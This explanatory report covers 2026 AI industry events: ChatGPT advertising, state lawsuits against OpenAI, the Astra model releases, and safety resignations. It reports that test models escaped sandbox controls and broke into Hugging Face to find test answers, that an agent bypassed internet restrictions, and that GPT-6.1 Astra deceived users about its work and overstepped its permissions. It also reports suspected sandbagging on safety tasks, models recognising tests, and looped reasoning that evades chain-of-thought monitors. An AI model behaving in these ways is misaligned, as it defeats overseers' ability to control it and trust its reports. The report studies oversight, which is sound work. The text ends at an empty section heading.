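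OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly, put them below ChatGPT's answers, and keep them from influencing the answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that depends on them earns more when people use its product more. A chatbot can increase use by being agreeable, and users who feel understood may come to rely on it. The company then has a growing financial reason to relax its rules.

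Hitzig compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later abandoned the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving users more control gave them less. Hitzig thought OpenAI might already be going the same way. OpenAI's principles forbid increasing engagement solely to earn more from advertising, but she cited reports that the company was already trying to increase the number of daily users, probably by making the model more flattering.

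Hitzig's argument is a prediction, and she did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its advertising rules. Although she had worked there, her evidence that the company was already pursuing engagement was second-hand. The incentive to hold people's attention also existed before ChatGPT had advertisements. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and that he bought one immediately. But advertising probably strengthens the incentive. Subscribers pay the same fee however long they chat, and longer chats use more of OpenAI's computing power, whereas with advertising a longer chat can bring in more money.

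She proposed three alternatives:

- Businesses that use AI for valuable work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to subsidize free or cheap access for everyone else, much as American telecom companies help pay for rural phone service.
- OpenAI would keep advertising but accept a board of independent experts and users' representatives, with binding authority over which conversations advertisers could exploit and what the company told users.
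- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their data. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data.

One company would find it difficult to introduce the surcharge alone, because business customers could move to a cheaper rival. A law could apply it to every company, as the telecom levy does. The cooperative would require a major change in how ChatGPT handles its users' data. The board is the most practical of the three, since OpenAI could create it without changing how it makes money, but the company would have to give up some control over a new source of revenue.

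OpenAI went ahead with advertising, which Altman had called a "last resort" two years earlier, as Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI announced advertising tests on 11 August 2026 and states on its help pages that teenagers' accounts do not show advertisements. That exemption protects a vulnerable group but does not address Hitzig's concern about adults' conversations.

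### Why the outcomes differed

Money is the most convincing explanation. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars every quarter, according to Tangermann, and advertising let it earn money from people who do not pay for ChatGPT. The critics in Hitzig's case were therefore asking OpenAI to restrict a business it needed. Adult mode might have attracted some subscribers, but AI Productivity's *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO* reports that investors questioned the point of a product with so much risk to the company's reputation and so little commercial benefit.

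Legal exposure probably also mattered, since explicit material could reach minors and families were already suing over suicides. But the lawsuits alone cannot explain why OpenAI later changed its mind. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, had sued in August 2025, two months before Altman announced the plan, so OpenAI knew about the danger when it went ahead. By March it had also run into trouble with age checks, faced objections from its own staff and advisers, and decided to concentrate on its main products.

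OpenAI could have ended its advertising tests even after they had begun. In the same week that it shelved adult mode, which nobody was using yet, it shut down Sora, a video app that people were already using. Adler published his criticism before adult mode's planned launch, while Hitzig's essay appeared after the advertising tests had begun, but this difference in timing does not fully explain the different outcomes.

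Adler's influence is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's employees, advisers and investors. He publicly made the case for evidence in his essay, but the reports on the decision credit people inside OpenAI and its investors.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in the first such lawsuit by a state. The complaint relies mainly on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, under which a company can be liable for a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for families and reliable on almost any subject while knowing that it could give false or dangerous answers. The state also argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language falsely suggest human qualities and encourage people to trust it.

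Former staff and directors appear throughout the complaint. It cites Jan Leike on safety losing out to "shiny products", William Saunders on rushed work, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley on Altman's honesty, and the "Right to Warn" letter. It also alleges that Leike's team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, instead of the promised 20%. Most of these statements come from press articles, social media and podcasts, although McCauley's are from court testimony. The statements matter because Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

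The statements are much better evidence about how OpenAI was run than about what ChatGPT did to its users. Florida emphasizes the single week of tests on GPT-4o, the model that Brooks, Raine and others used. But the team that ran those tests was looking for catastrophic risks, so more time might not have revealed that the model flattered vulnerable people. Adler's analysis of Brooks's conversations is more directly relevant.

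Florida also overstates some of its evidence. It claims in a footnote to the complaint that the rushed tests led Leike and Ilya Sutskever to leave, but neither man said so when he left. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings", but the complaint's factual allegations omit the best-documented example, OpenAI's exit agreements. They also do not mention Hitzig, adult mode or advertisements in ChatGPT.

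Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. The states mainly want penalties and changes to safety practices, but Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and work on self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The Federal Trade Commission has a separate inquiry.

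It is less clear whether the October complaints rely on former staff. Press accounts mention families' lawsuits and the July cyberattack, but no statements by former employees. The states allege, much as Florida did, that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety for profit. Florida used insiders' accounts to support that claim.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version in which it tries to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). This version is not supposed to call itself a teenager's friend or suggest that it has feelings. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the incidents in the October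 lawsuits may predate it, but the week before the states sued, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

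## The release of GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI spent much of the summer of 2026 dealing with the consequences of losing control of models it was testing. On 3 September it launched GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, two days after outside researchers warned that the model's design could make AI harder to supervise. On 28 September it abandoned the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had found the model less honest with users and more likely to overstep its instructions.

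### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. In July it ran difficult cybersecurity tests on the models, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The test environment was designed to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the controls, broke into Hugging Face's systems and compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, mainly to find answers to the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

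Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed chances to stop the breach by failing to act on several warning signs. One team noticed in late May that a model had forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related incident in early July did not understand the extent of the problem. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot".

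More incidents came to light over the following weeks. OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into Australian government and United Nations websites, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News.

Some critics blamed commercial pressure. Obsolete argued that OpenAI's lapses were probably connected to the company having fallen behind Anthropic. The argument relied mostly on timing, and its writer was about to publish a book on how to stop the AI race. OpenAI's investigation pointed to more immediate causes. The company's training had reinforced some forms of cheating, and the models rarely gave up on a task, even one that might have had no solution. Both explanations could be true, since a company in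 less of a hurry might have followed up on what its staff saw in May.

### Four weeks from warning to launch

Astra was a separate model, and OpenAI says it had no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions, including during training.

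OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cybersecurity. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but weakened that promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them.

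OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements for it.

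On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. It planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged this would hinder defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. It would not give a launch date, but released Astra two days later. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

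OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the first warning about its capabilities. The company had not announced a release date before August, so outsiders cannot work out how much time the safety work added. But the slowdown was more than a public relations exercise, because it interrupted training and took up computing power that OpenAI could have used for research. OpenAI had designed its new precautions to contain a model that could hack. Several of them depended on reading the model's reasoning, which became the subject of the next dispute.

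### Reasoning that nobody writes down

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. People can read these steps, and developers use other AI systems to search them for signs of misconduct. The chains of thought were important evidence after the Hugging Face breach because they recorded what the models had been trying to do.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer. An ordinary language model runs its input through a series of calculations once for each word or word fragment it writes. A looped model can repeat some of those calculations several times before it writes anything. Some of its reasoning can happen during these repetitions, which leave no text for a person to check.

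The technique saves money. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training their own on its output.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote on X that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had just helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that Greenblatt was working under contract to the evaluator METR and that the three of them spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Without written reasoning, Greenblatt said, the investigation would have been "greatly undermined", according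 to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'*

This experience left Greenblatt well qualified to explain why written reasoning matters. It was less useful for judging Astra, because the three had not gone to OpenAI to study that model. Greenblatt was reacting to a press report, and soon afterwards asked OpenAI whether the report was accurate. Obsolete says that OpenAI did not let the outside investigators examine a later incident, in which Astra and other agents took over a cluster of the company's research servers.

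Other critics were more cautious. Steven Adler, who had earlier criticized OpenAI over its plans for erotica, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford, who directs policy at the think tank AI Policy Network, called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that OpenAI had just promised to invest heavily in monitoring written reasoning.

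Several experts Kahn spoke to worried more about the precedent than about Astra. They thought that if OpenAI used the technique a little, its competitors might use it more, until nobody could follow how the leading models reached their decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, asked the company to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical limits. This was the most practical proposal in the debate, because a developer that gives up a cheaper design on its own may lose customers to one that keeps it.

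### OpenAI's replies

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours and blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on an AI safety forum, quotes him as saying that the depth of Astra's calculations was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of steps that have to follow one another before the model writes its next piece of text. By this measure, Astra had at most twice as much room for unwritten reasoning as GPT-4, which dates from 2023, three years earlier. Pachocki's colleagues Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll made similar statements.

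Greenblatt welcomed the figure but did not think it settled the matter, because OpenAI might have a "dial" that it had set low and could easily turn up. Greenblatt asked whether the company could run Astra with many more repetitions, and whether the design would make it tempting to add them in later models. If there were only a few repetitions and little to gain from more, Greenblatt wrote, the development would be "a lot less concerning". The forum post likewise treats Pachocki's figure as reassuring about Astra itself but not about any later models.

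OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said it had not intended this. Korbak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to the models' growing intelligence, not to changes in their architecture. Pachocki had also said that monitoring was becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture.

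The critics may therefore have been right that reasoning had become harder to monitor, but wrong to blame looping. OpenAI's explanation is in one respect more worrying, because developers could agree not to use looping. If reasoning becomes harder to monitor simply because models become more capable, banning one design will not keep it monitorable for long. Korbak said he was "deeply worried" about the trend and that monitoring written reasoning had "no good substitute now".

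Pachocki had helped write a 2025 position paper asking developers to measure how well people could monitor their models' reasoning and to report the results (The Next Web, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI did this for Astra, and its critics learned a lot from the results. But measuring a problem does not determine how bad it must be before a company holds back a model. At the launch, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer objected that nobody had said what that level was.

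He also told reporters that OpenAI might make up for the loss by monitoring the activity inside a model as well as its written reasoning, or by finding ways to make models write more, according to Axios. Five days after the launch, he warned in an essay that monitoring written reasoning was becoming less effective, Fortune (2026) reports. He had acknowledged the problem publicly, but critics could reasonably ask why OpenAI had released the model before it had a replacement for that monitoring.

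### Whether Astra was better behaved

OpenAI's main answer was that Astra needed less watching because it was better aligned, meaning more likely to do what people intended. The company had built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model faced very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor.

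These are large improvements, but Greenblatt was not encouraged that specific kinds of misconduct had fallen from a high rate to almost nothing. To Greenblatt, it looked like OpenAI was playing "whack-a-mole", suppressing the faults it knew about and leaving the underlying tendencies in place. A model can do very well on a test that resembles a recent accident and still fail in a situation nobody anticipated.

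Outside testers gave some support to this concern. The UK's AI Security Institute also simulated the circumstances of the summer's incidents. In the simulation, Astra wrote malicious code and used false identities to solve a task, sometimes after explicit instructions not to use the internet. The institute cautioned that Astra might not behave that way in reality, because it often considered whether the environment was simulated. Apollo Research saw little misconduct, but did not regard this as substantial evidence either way because Astra so often recognised that it was in a test.

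OpenAI accepted part of this criticism after the launch. On 9 September it revised the system card to add that observing no failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with the limits on monitoring. The qualification was fair, but it would have been more useful at launch, when customers were deciding whether to use the model.

Written reasoning is one of the best ways to find out whether a model behaves well because it has learned to or because it has noticed that it is being tested, so good test results become harder to interpret when the reasoning becomes harder to read. OpenAI's evidence still suggests that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol under most conditions, but it is much weaker support for the company's description of Astra as the world's most aligned model. Transformer called the decision to launch Astra "irresponsible".

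### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It wrote better than earlier models and could finish more difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and on 28 September the company said it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing tasks without asking for permission and sometimes using external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

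Overstepping instructions and misreporting work are more dangerous together. A user can often repair the damage when an agent oversteps its instructions and admits it, but may not find out until much later if the agent gives a false account of its work.

Jain described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, a model's tendency to stop before it has finished a task. Customers do not want an agent that gives up at the first obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models. But an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a security restriction as another obstacle. OpenAI had seen an extreme case in July, during the Hugging Face breach. Of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the breach, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and a less persistent model might have stopped trying.

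Press accounts disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the company was "scrapping" the release, while Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. CBS News said only that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company intended to find out what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

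"Cancelled" describes GPT-6.1 Astra more accurately than "delayed", because OpenAI replaced it with a later version, though customers waiting for a better Astra did have to wait some weeks longer. The decision did not apply to the whole GPT-6.1 generation, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model already on sale.

The timing is somewhat suspicious. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference and before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling on the industry to slow down. Cancelling a model made that call more believable. But the company has often used the conference to launch products, so cancelling one just beforehand was also inconvenient. In the terms used in the 2023 paper that Helen Toner co-wrote, this was a costly signal,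 though a moderate one because GPT-6 Astra remained on sale.

### The September pause and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI was already in another pause, which it said concerned different models. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to the Wall Street Journal. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

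The chatbot questions did little harm in themselves but, more importantly, they showed that the model could reach the live internet, which OpenAI had assumed was impossible in its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe. OpenAI then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, and decided never to resume the affected run. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, within hours of disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again in future.

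Training of these models was still on hold when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access. The episode suggests that the monitoring introduced over the summer was somewhat useful, although the response to the alert was slow.

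GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Subscribers to the main paid plans and outside programmers could use it immediately, at prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was also the company's first public model rated High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

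The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did not lead to a more cautious staged launch. The replacement was more capable, cheaper and available to paying users from the first day, whereas GPT-6 Astra had gone first to selected organisations. OpenAI may have become more confident in its safeguards, or competition may have left it little time for another slow introduction.

### Why one objection stopped a release

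OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra despite concerns from its own researchers as well as outsiders. The company's own tests had also found that Astra was harder to monitor. Korbak said publicly that he was worried about the trend, and so did Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and suspected that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on some safety tasks.

The subject of each objection seems to have mattered more. OpenAI regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on alignment tests, so the company could accept a decline in monitoring, at least temporarily. GPT-6.1 Astra, however, did worse on alignment itself.

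The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also easier to act on. Testers could compare the model directly with the previous version, and OpenAI could try to correct them with further training. Greenblatt was partly worried about what later models and other developers would do, and delaying GPT-6 Astra for a month would not have resolved that. Abandoning the design might have helped, but it would have been enormously expensive. GPT-6 Astra came from the largest training run in OpenAI's history, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week of its launch. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, meant giving up an improvement to a product that customers already had.

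Greenblatt and the other outside critics also had little chance of stopping the launch, because they didn't know about the design until The Information revealed it on the day OpenAI declared the model ready. OpenAI's own researchers could raise their concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company had announced anything.

Public criticism may have made OpenAI more willing to cancel a model by late September, but Jain attributed the decision to the test results and did not mention the critics. Outsiders can check much less about the cancellation than about the launch of GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI published a long system card. They know GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from Jain's description, so they cannot verify how badly it performed or how strict the standard was.

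## The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, five days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October, five days after the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Coxon objected to the race between the companies and Robinson to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing whatever goes wrong, so neither was mainly attacking a particular model.

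### Unease before September

Staff at the leading developers had voiced similar worries all year. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left and warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That is too vague to be much use as evidence, since he could have meant a dispute over a release or ordinary human weakness.

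In the same month, Anthropic weakened the pause promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes this as abandoning a unilateral commitment. Any link between Sharma's departure and the new policy would be a guess, but Anthropic's reason for the change closely resembles the reasoning Coxon attacked seven months later.

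*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. An employee who signs with a thousand others takes a much smaller risk than the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did, since there were only thirteen of them, six anonymous.

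AInauten's *I worked at OpenAI* describes how the signatories asked the US government to find a way to pace AI. That request fits the problem as Anthropic saw it, since a government could slow every American company at once. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, was less convinced that a company had to wait for government action. He argued in the Guardian that a developer that invests in safety and accepts longer development cycles does not automatically lose the race.

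### Coxon's case against the race

Coxon, who was 27, had joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* says he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he believed it was more open about safety. He had been at Anthropic for only about four months when he resigned.

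He announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who chose sensible words for the press admitted their fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

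The reasoning he attributed to Anthropic has some merit. If a less careful rival is going to build the same system anyway, a careful company may do some good by building it first. But every company can reason like this, and they cannot all be the most careful. Each one that speeds up also gives the others a reason to do the same. A company that wants to continue also has a motive to think badly of its competitors. In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

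Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly therefore mainly meant, in Anthropic's case, that it was irresponsible to join such a race at all, however carefully the company ran its tests. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarised his posts as saying that the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, which goes somewhat further than what he told Axios about his own experience.

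He was more hopeful about solutions than most of the coverage suggested. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which translated most of the thread into Croatian, includes his view that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had made it easier for American developers to agree on a pace. He wrote that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

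Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people were supposed to do about the danger. This is a little unfair, because he had just suggested a ban. But he made the suggestion in a sentence on social media, without a plan for imposing the ban or checking that other countries were observing it.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asked whether Coxon could have done more good by staying. He had raised his concerns with his managers and, according to The Free Press Journal, switched to safety research a week before he left. A week was too short for a fair trial, but Mint quotes him as saying that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race." A pretraining researcher with four months at the company also had little say over whether Anthropic raced,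 so he gave up little influence by leaving.

### Forfeited shares and help with publicity

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The shares might have been worth a great deal, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized that company too.

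This was a costly signal, in the sense used in the 2023 paper Helen Toner co-wrote, and a clearer one than most earlier resignations. Axios points out that other researchers who left over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their stock. The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but not that he was right about the danger.

Some people on the political right accused him of being a plant meant to frighten lawmakers into restricting the industry. The Washington Post wrote that they had "little evidence". Althouse's *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) quotes that passage and disputes it.

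Later in September, Pirate Wires, which covers technology and politics, made a more specific accusation. It reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances as his posts spread. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says that Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the risk of extinction from AI.

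Fox News' Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, and he replied, "Not at all." He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative site, adds that he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

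Coxon's statement to the Post could be true even if the firm started working for him the next day. His answer to Baier is much harder to reconcile with Pirate Wires' report, and neither he nor the firm responded to the outlet's questions. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes this as an ordinary press embargo that anyone with an announcement might arrange. Using a publicist would not have been shameful either. If the report is right, Coxon's mistake was to deny using one. That would be a reason to doubt his account of the publicity, but his claims about AI do not depend on it.

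The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a broader objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry and chose his moment with help from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. Goertzel accepts that the fear "seems heartfelt". If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon is less useful as a witness, because his fear would not have begun with his work. The views of people inside the companies who agreed with Coxon would then matter more than his own.

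### Colleagues who agreed in public

Former employees had issued such warnings for years, usually without open support from colleagues who stayed. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

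Samuel Marks, who had criticized xAI over Grok 4 the year before, wrote about the whole industry, including his employer, Anthropic. Nolan reported that Marks, speaking for himself, said more senior employees were more concerned. Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

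Some people at OpenAI agreed too. According to The Free Press Journal, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, estimated the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". Anthropic gave a blander official statement, telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

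Hubinger's statement is the most important of these, but it is easy to read too much into it. He reported no new experiment. His estimate covers the next ten years, whereas Coxon wrote about the end of the current decade. He also did not endorse Coxon's decision to leave, since he was staying to work on the problem. Nolan compares his figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or at 10% when asked specifically about this happening through a loss of control. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, and that some think it is effectively zero.

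Hubinger's admission about the plan is more informative than his percentage, because he is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. He has no special way of knowing the probability of an unprecedented event.

### The chief executives' calls for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It began with two of Coxon's concerns, the Hugging Face breach and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," Amodei told CNN the next day. Sam Altman publicly endorsed Amodei's plan, according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, and Elon Musk also called for pacing. Asianet Newsable reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia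 opposed a broad slowdown and preferred safeguards that would let development continue.

Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but not about how to respond to it. As paddo points out, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Coxon also argued that the decision to enter the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators, but Anthropic would still decide how fast to go. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

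That judgement is too harsh, because outside evaluators can embarrass a company, and a chief executive who has called for restraint will find it harder to defend a rushed launch. But Amodei had not promised to give up any model. OpenAI, whose chief executive had endorsed the plan, had on 28 August started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or tone, but the executives he put pressure on were already moving toward more caution. Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as MPR News reports. Both companies had paused some of their tests after the summer's break-ins, and the July letter had made similar demands.

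### Robinson's case against trial and error

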